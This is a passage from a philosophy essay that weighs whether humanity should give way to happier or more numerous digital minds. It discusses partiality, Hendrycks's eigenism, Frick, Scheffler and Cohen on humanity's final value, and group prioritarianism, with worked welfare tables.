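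Utilitarians defend some partiality, because the world is happier if parents give special attention to their own children. This defence gives no reason against replacing humanity. If digital parents loved their children as much as we love ours and were a hundred times happier, their attachments would add more to general happiness than ours.

Savulescu discussed beings better than us in a 2010 essay whose title ends with "What Do We Owe the Gods?" According to Grau, he argues that we have duties to posthumans and radically enhanced humans, and he criticizes Williams at length. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, calls the essay the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Savulescu claims that the difference Williams sees between speciesism and racism is accidental, because a racist could treat race as a basic reason without offering any rationalization, and people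 who favour humans could offer bad rationalizations, such as that only humans have souls. He also denies that critics of speciesism must believe in a cosmic order, since they can appeal to properties that humans value and to the badness of suffering.

Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, not how they must work. Our concern for humanity may be as basic as any value we could use to justify it, which would explain why we find it hard to give a further reason. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's imaginary racist, who can't give a further reason either, because a preference for one's own kind isn't acceptable just because it is basic. Grau himself claims only that being human can matter morally. He doesn't try to say when or how much, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have a moral status as high as ours or higher.

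### Agent-relative reasons

Many philosophers explain why some loyalties are acceptable by appealing to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who you are and how you are related to others. Everyone near a drowning child has a reason to help her, but if she is my daughter, I have a further reason that others don't. Promises and friendships also create such reasons. I can therefore believe that everyone's life is equally valuable and still think that I owe more to some people than to others.

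A critic of replacement can use partiality towards humanity in two ways. She can accept that the digital future would be better but deny that we have most reason to bring it about. Or she can give human welfare extra weight when she ranks the futures, and call the human one better from our standpoint. Either way, the digital minds have matching reasons to favour themselves. Partiality can therefore justify human resistance to replacement, but it doesn't show that digital minds, which might be stronger than us, would be wrong to take their own side.

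Shulman and Bostrom mention agent-relative reasons as one possible basis for human privileges. They observe that governments already act on something similar by giving more help to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer, would benefit more and are at least as worthy of aid. They also mention contractarian theories, on which humans might be entitled to a large share of resources because we are powerful. That would protect us only while we remained powerful.

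### Species, community and shared history

Citizens of the same country usually share laws, schools and a history, and few people think citizens should favour one another because of their genes. So we need to ask what people are partial to when they are partial to humanity. The table shows who would be included under three possible answers.

| | Same species | Same community | Shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
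| A stranger on another continent | Yes | Barely | In part |
| A human born in 2500 | Yes | No | In part |
| A human who has moved to a computer | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| An AI colleague of twenty years | No | Yes | Yes |
| A newly designed blissful mind | No | No | Very little |

All three answers allow us to favour living humans over newly designed minds, but they differ about almost everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could join our society as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. We might then have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. If partiality rests on community, it counts against sudden replacement by strangers but not gradual replacement by AIs that have become our friends and colleagues.

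Species membership is a clearer boundary, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much on its own. If you discovered that your husband of thirty years was an alien who only looked human, you might be shocked, but you would hardly think he had lost his special claim to your concern.

Shared history is a more promising basis for caring about future people, whom we will never meet, because they could carry on our languages, institutions and unfinished projects. But digital minds could carry these on too, and some might do it more faithfully than our great-grandchildren.

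### The comparison with racial supremacy

Shulman and Bostrom urge caution about defending special privileges for humans, because people have used similar views, now discredited, to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals. They say we should ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. As one test, they suggest two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

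- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two minds that work in the same way and have the same experiences are equal in moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on computer chips.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** such minds are also equal in moral status if one was born and the other was built.

These principles rule out favouring humans merely because we are made of flesh or our mothers gave birth to us, but they allow partiality. A father can agree that every child in the school has the same moral status as his son and still pay only for his son's piano lessons.

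The principles also don't settle how we should treat minds that work very differently from ours. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds might differ more from one another than a human mind does from a cat's, so we may well owe them different things. But they add that such differences can't justify treating a mind worse than a human if the differences give that mind a higher moral status or more to gain.

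The historical comparison is harder to answer than the principles. If a white supremacist stopped claiming that white people are superior and said only that they matter more to him, we would still object to his politics, so mattering more to us can't be enough to justify a loyalty. It also matters what people use the loyalty for. A small nation trying to keep its language alive and an empire forcing its language on its neighbours both act from national loyalty, but only the empire does wrong. Williams observes that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones.

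Humans who resist their own replacement are like the small nation, while those who own all the hardware and make digital minds work for nothing are like the empire. Shulman and Bostrom themselves think we could defend some human property rights and privileges as a compromise. They compare this to protecting minorities whose support is expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

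### How much extra weight?

If humans may favour humanity, the next question is how strongly. The simplest proposal is to multiply human welfare by a fixed weight. This favours one human over the digital minds that could use the same resources only if the weight exceeds the number of those minds multiplied by the ratio of their average welfare to the human's.

| Digital minds per human | Welfare of each | Human weight must exceed |
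|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 120 | 100 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The third row is the running example, and the number of minds in the fourth comes from Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of energy costs. A large enough difference in welfare will override any weight we choose.

A weight above 1,000 is already hard to defend in other cases. If 80 happy years give a human a welfare of 1, then 0.001 is about a month of happy life. With such a weight, we should be willing to give one human an extra happy month even if doing so takes from a digital mind as much welfare as a whole happy human life contains. Giving humans absolute priority, so that any human interest outranks any digital one, would avoid the need to choose a number, but it would also make it right to torture a billion digital minds to spare one human a mosquito bite.

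A fixed weight can also lead to all-or-nothing results. If each side's welfare grows in proportion to its resources, a human weight of 999 implies that the digital minds in the running example should get everything, while a weight of 1,001 implies that they should get nothing.

The results are less extreme if humans need only a small share of resources for most of their welfare. Suppose that the 0.01% reserved for humans in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives them 90% of the welfare they would have with all resources, that digital welfare is proportional to resources, and that an all-digital future would contain a million times as much welfare as an all-human one. Human welfare must then count about 111 times as much as digital welfare to justify reserving the 0.01%, and about ten million times as much to justify keeping the other 99.99% as well. Moderate partiality can therefore justify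 a reserve for humanity much more easily than it can justify excluding digital minds altogether.

### Refusing a sacrifice

Partiality could also be a permission instead of a weight. I may refuse to give a stranger one of my kidneys, but I may not take one of his. Similarly, we might be permitted to refuse to make way for happier minds, but not to harm them for our own benefit. We could then keep the electricity we need to live, but we couldn't torture anyone to avoid a mosquito bite.

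Williams seems to have something like this in mind when he considers aliens who want to eat us. He thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and he quotes what Max Stirner wrote about an attacking tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

This fits ordinary moral opinion better than any multiplier does, but the protection it gives is limited, partly because it depends on who is entitled to what. If humans and existing digital minds both have a claim to the power grid, humans who keep all of it are taking more than their share rather than refusing to make a sacrifice. Switching off a running mind to free its hardware also looks more like harming it than like declining to help.

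The permission also applies only to people who would have to sacrifice something. In Shiller's gentle extinction, nobody dies early, so the living may give up little apart from their wish for humanity to continue. They can refuse replacement if they care about this a great deal, but if they don't, there is nobody else to refuse on behalf of humans who will never be born.

Finally, a permission to favour humanity can withstand very large differences in welfare only if it has no upper limit. Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give extra weight to their own projects, even when something else would be better impartially. If that extra weight is fixed, sufficiently happy minds will outweigh it. A defender would have to say that nobody ever has to give up her life for strangers' happiness, however much is at stake. Many people believe this about an individual's life, but it is less clear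 that it applies to the survival of a species.

### Hendrycks's eigenism

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) sets out the theory that his essay on AI companies recommends in place of utilitarianism. He thinks partiality needs no special permission, because caring about people close to us is a way of caring about ourselves.

On this view, what makes you who you are is a pattern of information that includes your memories, values, relationships and projects. Other people carry parts of it. Your spouse remembers things that nobody else knows about you, and your child may share your way of seeing the world. You should aim for the outcome with the greatest total of connected wellbeing,

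*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where each *w* is an individual's wellbeing and each *c* is that individual's connectedness to you. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same value. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

To calculate connectedness, he treats the pattern as separate pieces of information. Everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, following the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing credit for joint work. An individual's connectedness is the sum of their shares divided by the total information in the pattern. A memory that only you and your sister have contributes a lot to her connectedness. Her knowledge of English contributes almost nothing, because so many other people know it.

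Under the same rule, a thousand identical copies of an AI share the credit that one would have had. Deleting 999 of them therefore loses very little, just as *Hamlet* would survive if someone shredded all but one of its last thousand copies. Deleting one becomes more serious once the AIs have had different conversations and formed different memories.

Hendrycks also applies the formula to communities. He argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intensely than humans can. The mayor's job is to look after the community's own pattern, and the supercomputer is not part of that pattern. For the same reason, he thinks humanity should not replace itself with trillions of AIs whose lives are barely worth living. They would carry only the generic parts of our pattern, such as common knowledge, and would divide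 the credit for those parts into tiny shares.

### When the newcomers are happier

Imagine a community of 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1. Suppose 80% of the community's pattern is distinctive and split equally among them, so that each person carries a part nobody else has. Everyone carries the other 20%, which is generic. Each person then has a connectedness of 0.01, so the community's total is 1. We can either add 1,000 digital minds that carry only the generic 20%, or replace the humans with them.

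| Population | Digital minds at 0.1 | Digital minds at 1 | Digital minds at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans and digital minds | 0.84 | 1 | 19 |
| Digital minds alone | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20 |

The first column illustrates a result Hendrycks derives in an appendix. Adding barely happy strangers makes things worse because some of the credit for the generic information passes from happier individuals to less happy ones. In the second column, the digital minds are as happy as the humans, but replacing the humans still loses 80% of the total.

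But the derivation depends on the newcomers being less happy than the existing members. In the last column they are happier, and the same formula favours replacement by 20 to 1. The number of digital minds makes no difference, since ten of them alone would also have a total of 20. Eigenism therefore answers the argument from numbers but not the argument from intensity.

At a welfare of 100, the digital minds need to carry only a little more than 1% of the community's pattern for replacement to be better. Hendrycks says such minds would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. That may be true of some designs, but minds that learned from humanity's books, letters and recordings could easily carry more than 1%. His verdict about Chicago also depends on the supercomputer having almost no connection to the city.

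He also offers an optional version of the theory that protects people whom nobody could replace. It measures such a person's wellbeing by its logarithm, which falls towards minus infinity as wellbeing approaches zero, so no finite gain could make up for her death. But to allow for negative wellbeing, he then uses ln(*w* + 1), which is zero when *w* is zero, so the absolute protection disappears. A happy, irreplaceable human with a welfare of 1 now counts for about 0.69, while an easily replaced digital mind with a welfare of 100 still counts for 100, which makes the case for replacement stronger than it was without the logarithm.

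For individuals, the theory implies very strong partiality. Hendrycks gives illustrative estimates of how connected others are to a typical person.

| | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| AI companion, if it is sentient | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| All 8.1 billion human strangers together | 0.007 |

These figures imply that you should save your best friend rather than all the strangers on Earth, if each person had the same amount to lose and we ignore effects on other people you care about. Hendrycks adds that we have other reasons not to harm strangers, because we benefit from living among people who condemn cruelty and because persons maintain the institutions we all depend on. But strangers' own welfare should surely count for more than these figures imply.

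Hendrycks also hopes that AIs will adopt the theory. An AI that shared years of private history with someone would lose part of itself if that person died, so it would have a selfish reason to protect her. He therefore wants AIs to form deep ties with particular people, and he worries about systems that treat hundreds of millions of users alike. Such ties might make digital minds' partiality less dangerous to us. But by his estimates, an AI could be devoted to its companion and care very little about anyone else.

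### One weight for every AI

Economists have a simpler way to represent the choice. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define society's welfare at each moment as

*U*(*C*) + *λV*(*X*),

and add it up over time, giving less weight to later years. Here *U*(*C*) is the value of what humans consume. *X* is the activity of AIs that use up resources without doing what people really wanted, in places where nobody can check or where checking costs too much. *V*(*X*) is whatever value this activity has for the AIs. The "identity parameter" *λ* runs from 0 to 1.

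On the Parasite View, where *λ* is 0, the AIs are only tools and the resources they use in this way are wasted. On the Successor View, where *λ* is 1, the AIs are our evolutionary descendants and the resources are their inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to nothing without making things worse overall, if the AIs gained enough.

If we read *V* as the AIs' welfare, the human in the running example takes priority over the ten digital minds only if *λ* is below 0.001, the reciprocal of the earlier weight of 1,000. Someone who set *λ* at 0.01 would still have to favour the digital minds by 10 to 1, even though that value might seem strongly biased towards humans.

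A single parameter also conflates whether an AI has any welfare with how much that welfare should count. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) separates the two questions. The economist first decides which AIs have welfare, and acting autonomously or planning strategically isn't enough for an AI to qualify. Even among AIs that have welfare, a single weight would treat an AI colleague of twenty years the same as a mind built this morning, whereas eigenism would give them very different weights. Catalini and colleagues present *λ* as a choice about whether AIs are morally valid successors, without arguing for a particular value. They suggest that enhancing human abilities might make the choice unnecessary by leading humans and AIs to see the world alike, though they concede that beings who agree about physics can still want different things.

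### People who feel closer to AI

Suppose Maria has spent twenty years with an AI companion, distrusts most people and would like AIs to inherit the Earth. If people may favour humanity because it is their own group, she can apparently favour AIs for the same reason. Williams could call her a collaborator, but on his view there is no neutral standpoint from which to show that she has picked the wrong side. In the economists' model, she can give AIs' interests the same weight as ours by setting *λ* at 1. She can't give them more weight, but only because the model doesn't allow values above 1.

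Hendrycks can say more, because connectedness depends on shared information, not on how close Maria feels. His estimates imply that her AI companion should count for about ten times as much to her as all human strangers together. But nearly all other AIs are strangers to her, so her love for one of them gives her very little reason to want billions of others to replace humanity. I am in much the same position, however. I will never meet most human beings, present or future, and my love for my family gives me equally little reason to prefer human strangers to AIs I will never meet.

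If partiality only permits people to refuse sacrifices, we don't have to settle whose loyalty is correct. Maria may leave her savings to AIs, just as she could leave them to a cats' home. But she may not give away what belongs to other people, who are free to keep their resources for human children. This limit would prevent her from imposing replacement on anyone else, but humanity could still disappear if enough people came to feel as she does.

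## Would humanity's end be a loss that greater welfare cannot make good?

If humanity disappeared because everyone had come to feel as Maria does, many of us would think something terrible had happened. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the deaths alone can't explain this, because billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The difference is that other people will outlive them. We need to know why that matters, and whether it would be enough for digital minds to outlive them instead.

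### Dying out and being gone

Torres's three kinds of view about extinction, mentioned earlier, depend on the difference between the event of going extinct and the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, only the event matters. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is bad as well. On pro-extinction views, that absence is better than our continued existence, because life contains too much suffering or because we do too much damage to other species. Most people who hold pro-extinction views still condemn killing.

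Torres considers several ways in which a superintelligence might bring about our extinction.

| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone to stop having children | Nothing bad happens | Very bad | Good |
| Kills everyone with drones or engineered diseases | Very bad | Very bad, and the loss of the future may be far worse than the deaths | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards |
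| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad | Most would condemn the killing but prefer the world afterwards |

These categories don't fit replacement neatly. A total utilitarian has a further-loss view if an unconscious superintelligence kills us, because the world loses all the happiness of future generations, but thinks the world is better without us if the superintelligence is happy enough. Torres sets this complication aside by assuming, for further-loss views, that the superintelligence has no moral value. A critic of replacement needs to find a loss that remains even when our successors are happy.

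Torres lists several possible losses from humanity's end. Works of art would decay, our scientific projects would remain unfinished, and the universe might lose its only moral agents. Nobody would remember the dead, which the philosopher Günther Anders called a "second death". But digital minds could preserve the art, finish the science, act morally and remember the dead, so a critic of replacement has to explain what would still be missing.

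### What people say about extinction

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only the last outcome destroys humanity's whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater.

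Each participant saw one of up to five versions. In three of them, the catastrophe killed people, killed zebras or made people sterile. In the fourth, it killed people, and the text added a reminder that survivors could have a long future. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table gives the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from nothing to 80%.

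| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Deaths of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Deaths, with a reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Deaths, with a wonderful future at stake | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855. The other samples were 196 students and 71 people devoted to preventing extinction. The results show that Parfit was right about the public. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims, and pay more attention to the lost future when the direct harm is smaller or when someone reminds them of that future. Sterilization is the closest of these cases to Shiller's gentle extinction, though Shiller's is voluntary. The effect of the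 sterilization case in the American sample was not quite statistically significant.

Concern for how happy our successors will be may not fully explain the result in the last row. In that version, the description of extinction also included the line "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", and some participants may have reacted to this instead of the lost happiness. The happy people in the story were also human, so we can't infer from the result what participants would say about happy digital minds.

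In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. Psychologists don't seem to have asked people directly about replacement by happier beings. Someone who mainly fears the loss of human progress might accept successors who continued it.

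### Frick on humanity's final value

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and that the right response to this value is to sustain it. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that Frick compares humanity in this respect to cultures, natural wonders and great works of art. In Frick's view, what makes us special includes our complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history.

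We can cherish something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that we can want to preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting to build more sphinxes. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, because individual humans die and others must take their place. But someone who wants to preserve a forest needn't want it to be larger. So Frick can say that humanity should last a long time without saying that there should be as many people as possible.

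Unlike strong person-affecting views and contractualism, Frick's view therefore gives us a reason to oppose replacement even when it harms nobody, as in Shiller's gentle extinction. It gives us no matching reason to create the digital minds. They might have language, morality and art, and so have final value of their own. But if the right response to final value is to sustain what has it, that value would give us a reason to look after a digital civilization once it existed, but no reason to start one. The digital minds' welfare could still be a reason to create them, unless we also accept Frick's other claim, that our reasons to make people happy depend on their existing.

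Frick cares about more than the survival of the species. He imagines a series of human generations, each of which starts from scratch and never learns that the others existed. He thinks much of what we mean by humanity would then be lost, even though the species survived. He also says we have a reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". So his view supports preserving the species together with its culture and its memory of the past. It doesn't obviously support preserving our present way of living, since people might flourish in very different ways.

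This helps with the hundred exchanges in the running example, where it seemed odd to object only to the last. Finneron-Burns describes a similar case where a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can just about survive but can't rebuild the population. Humans still exist, but humanity seems to be over. If she is right, the exchanges destroy humanity's final value well before the hundredth, though no single exchange clearly destroys it.

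### Scheffler on what we already value

Samuel Scheffler starts from our own attitudes. He thinks valuing a thing is close to being conceptually connected with wanting it to last. If you value songs, friendships or family celebrations, you have a reason to want them to continue, and those that depend on human beings will disappear with us.

*Death and the Afterlife*, in Boston Review, argues that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own survival. Everyone knows they will die, and most people still find plenty worth doing. But if we learned that humanity was about to disappear, it argues, we would find it much harder to see anything else as important. For example, a researcher might wonder why she should look for a cure that nobody will live to use.

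If Scheffler is right, replacement might harm the last human generations by causing them to lose interest in much of what makes their lives good. But his examples mostly concern a future with nobody in it. The researcher might be just as motivated if her work would help digital minds understand biology, and a composer might be glad to have a digital audience. Digital successors would be less of a comfort to parents who want their family to continue.

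The protection also depends on what people value. According to Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. We can't be attached to digital minds that don't exist yet. This explains why we have a reason to keep what we have even if we would value the replacement just as much once it arrived. But Scheffler doesn't think we have a general duty to care about every valuable thing, so a generation that no longer cared about human traditions would lack this reason to preserve them.

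Scheffler adds a reason that doesn't depend on attachment. He thinks the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend "the chain of human generations" into the indefinite future, as long as people can flourish. Our attachments give us reason to preserve our culture, our projects and whatever we love about human life, but only this further reason clearly counts against replacing us with digital successors who share all our interests.

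Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening humanity's end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. A supporter of replacement could say that happier minds would bring about this conflict much sooner.

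### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing beyond how much value it has. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as we might an old cathedral, or for its special relation to us, as someone might value her grandmother's chipped teapot.

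Nebel quotes Cohen's example of a fine statue that someone destroys to make a "merely somewhat better one". Cohen thinks this treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Similarly, someone who replaces humanity because digital minds would contain more welfare treats humanity as a mere vessel for welfare. This objection doesn't depend on anyone suffering, so Cohen's bias in favor of existing valuable things also counts against harmless replacement.

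Of these three philosophers, Cohen most directly protects the human way of living. His bias applies to any existing thing that is valuable in itself, which could include our species, our languages, and the usual course of a human life from childhood to old age. He also suggests we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. Designing minds to have exactly the pleasures and desires that yield the most welfare seems an extreme case of the shaping he objects to.

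Nebel agrees that we shouldn't care about valuable things only for the value they contain, but he doesn't think this shows that exchanging them is wrong. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but gained another that was valuable in the same way, you might have little to regret, even though you valued the first for its own sake. We also have no reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one instead.

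He also points out that Cohen's principle can't explain why we should restore what we have lost. Suppose that digital minds had already replaced humanity and could bring us back from stored embryos by giving up part of their own civilization. Because the principle protects what already exists, it would give them a reason to preserve their civilization but no reason to bring us back.

Nebel prefers a conservatism that covers only valuable things for which life can go well or badly. This clearly protects individual people and existing digital minds. It would protect humanity only if things could be good or bad for humanity itself, and not just for its members. If they can't, gentle extinction might be no objection to replacement on this view.

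Others explain Cohen's cases differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) notes that a consequentialist can handle many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. An exact copy of the statue would then be worth less than the original, and a digital civilization might similarly lack the value that humanity has because of its long history. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) says that we become attached to valuable things in our lives and that breaking these attachments hurts. That would be a reason to favour humanity over minds nobody has met, but a weak one if our attachment faded over many generations.

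### Would digital minds be our heirs?

Some writers define humanity so broadly that replacement needn't end it. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological, and Toby Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that we give rise to. Torres notes that on such definitions a superintelligence could kill all of us without causing human extinction, because it would itself count as humanity. This would still be a horrible crime, and the choice of definition can't settle whether we would lose anything that matters.

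Finneron-Burns describes two more cases in which the species survives but loses what we care about. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and in the other, everyone's life is wretched. Such cases suggest that our biology matters less than our capacities and achievements, which AIs could also have. She resists this conclusion by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would end if AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

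Finneron-Burns explains why bodies matter by appealing to Williams's idea that it matters to us that our own kind does these things. But that is an appeal to partiality, which won't persuade someone like Maria. She also concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without us than for humanity to go extinct. This is hard to accept, because a planet where happy digital minds play Bach and argue about the causes of the French Revolution is surely better than a dead one, even if we would rather humans did these things.

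Digital minds could in some ways be better heirs than human beings. In Frick's story of generations that start from scratch, each generation is human but knows nothing of us. Digital minds that had read our books and letters would preserve more of our history. They might also honour our debts to the past. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that if we let humanity end, we would wrong people who made great sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices would not have been worthwhile. Digital heirs might satisfy a scientist who gave up her health for knowledge, but probably not a soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in peace.

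Digital minds would find it harder to continue the human way of living. Human lives involve growing up slowly, getting bored, falling ill, and knowing that we and everyone we love will die. Designers could make digital minds happier by leaving out much of this, which was one of Shulman and Bostrom's routes to greater welfare. But the more designers leave out, the weaker the minds' claim to be continuing our way of life. If designers leave out very little, the minds may be no happier than we are, in which case the argument from intensity fails.

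The argument from numbers can survive this dilemma. Suppose digital copies of human minds live in simulated towns, where they keep our culture and marry, quarrel, grow old and die much as we do. Ten of them can live on the resources of one biological human, so they have ten times our total welfare. Anyone who still objects to replacing us with them must care about human bodies, biological descent or the particular humanity that already exists. Cohen's bias could justify an objection on the last ground, but only if the gain in welfare isn't too large.

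### How much is humanity worth?

Cohen doesn't say how large a gain would override the bias toward existing value. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes his request that readers not expect him to say how far we should honour that truth when it conflicts with others. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* calls the bias "non-absolute". Destroying a statue for a slightly better one is wrong, but the gain is far larger in the running example, where the ten digital minds have a thousand times the human's welfare.

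A defender could reply that a thousand times the welfare doesn't mean a thousand times the value. A shopping centre might give its visitors far more pleasure than the medieval church it replaced without being a greater building. This shows that we can't compare humanity with a digital civilization just by adding up welfare. But welfare still counts for something, so we need to know how much of it humanity's own value can outweigh.

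Fanciullo objects to all views on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people, including Frick's and Scheffler's. He thinks there is no principled way to decide when bad lives outweigh that value. Most of us would prefer a future in which every life is barely worth living to extinction. But suppose those lives become slightly worse, one at a time, until every life is barely not worth living. Defenders of humanity's additional value would presumably say that extinction is now better. The bad lives must therefore have begun to outweigh that value at some point, and any particular point seems arbitrary.

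It doesn't help to say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, because we would still have to say where they become worse. Fanciullo admits that there may be a correct weight that we can't discover, but he thinks this should make us suspicious of the extra value.

The problem gets worse with digital minds. In the earlier comparison, the digital successors had 99,900 more units of welfare than the 100 human successors, so the human future is better only if humanity's survival is worth more than that. Suppose it is worth 100,000. If we add this amount whenever humanity survives, a future in which each of the 100 human successors has a welfare of −999 is better than one in which nobody follows us. That is absurd, since each of their lives would be about a thousand times as bad as a happy human life is good.

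The best reply is that humanity's survival has this value only when people flourish, which fits what Frick and Scheffler say. Fanciullo considers a version on which the value disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero. He objects that the value would then be no greater than the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living. But the point at which a value disappears doesn't tell us how large it was before. A marriage may be worth a great deal to a couple and worth nothing once they despise each other. To avoid a sudden drop, we could say that the value of humanity's survival shrinks gradually, from a great deal to nothing, as fewer people flourish.

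We would still have to choose a weight, but so does anyone who cares about more than one thing. People who value both liberty and safety can't say exactly how many accidents would justify a speed limit, but few conclude that liberty has no value. So Fanciullo's objection doesn't seem to be a good reason to reject humanity's final value. The objection is more troubling for someone who uses that value to justify keeping all our resources, because the value would then have to be enormous.

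The loss of welfare from keeping humanity going needn't be so large if humans can survive on only part of the world's resources. Suppose that those resources could support either eight billion humans with a welfare of 1 each or eighty billion digital minds with a welfare of 100 each. The table shows how much welfare we would give up in each generation by using some of the resources for humans.

| Humans we keep | Share of resources | Welfare given up | Equivalent in digital lives |
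|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion | 100% | About 8 trillion | About 80 billion |
| One million | 0.0125% | About 1 billion | About 10 million |

A million people could keep up universities, orchestras and hospitals, and have children who did the same. Their share of resources would be close to the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom propose to reserve for humans. The welfare given up for this reserve also doesn't grow if digital minds spread to other planets, because it depends only on how much welfare the reserved resources could produce. Like moderate partiality, final value can therefore justify a human reserve much more easily than an all-human future. If humanity's survival is worth more than 10 million blissful digital lives, complete replacement is a mistake, but replacing 99.99% of humanity without harming anyone might not be.

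A defender of humanity could object that a reserve doesn't preserve enough. Most of the world's languages and traditions would disappear if only a million people were left. Those people might also have little say over their own future and feel that nothing they did mattered in a world run by far more capable minds. On Frick's view, we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, and a community that survived only as an exhibit might not flourish. But these are reasons to make the reserve larger and give it real independence, and even a hundred million people would need only 1.25% of the resources.

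## Does a varied future count for more than one filled with a single kind of happy mind?

People who want some humans to live alongside digital minds needn't claim that humanity has a value of its own. Two recent theories count only welfare, but give extra welfare of one kind less weight the more of it there already is. Frank Hong sorts welfare by the group that has it, and William MacAskill sorts it by what the lives or experiences are like. If the future already contained billions of blissful digital minds, either theory might favour adding some humans over adding more digital minds.

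### Priority for the worse-off group

Hong begins with cases where we seem to care about groups as well as individuals. Suppose two people are equally well off and equally qualified for a job, but one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many of us would think hiring that person does more good. Or suppose we can either protect the last habitat of 100 polar bears, who would each have 5 units of welfare per year, or build a shopping mall there that gives 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many of us would save the bears. Philosophers usually explain such judgments by valuing diversity, biodiversity or justice for its own sake. Hong thinks one claim about welfare can explain them all: a benefit does more good when it goes to a worse-off group.

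He calls this theory group prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarians apply a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly, like the square root) to each individual's welfare. Hong adds up the welfare within each group first and applies the function to the group's total. The value of a world is

*g*(*H*) + *g*(*D*),

where *H* is the total welfare of humans, *D* is the total welfare of digital minds and *g* is the concave function. On the ordinary theory, each new digital mind starts at the steep end of the curve. On Hong's, ten new digital minds add little if their group already has an enormous total.

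In his main case, digital minds turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do. If humans get *x*% of the resources, then *H* is *x* and *D* is 1,000 × (100 − *x*). With a square root for *g*, humans should get about 0.1%. With a logarithm, they should get half however efficient digital minds are, because multiplying a group's welfare by 1,000 only adds a constant to its logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make the end of either group infinitely bad, so the table uses the logarithm of each total plus 1. This barely changes the best share.

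| Human share of resources | Score with square root | Score with logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 316.23 | 11.51 |
| 0.1% | 316.39 | 11.61 |
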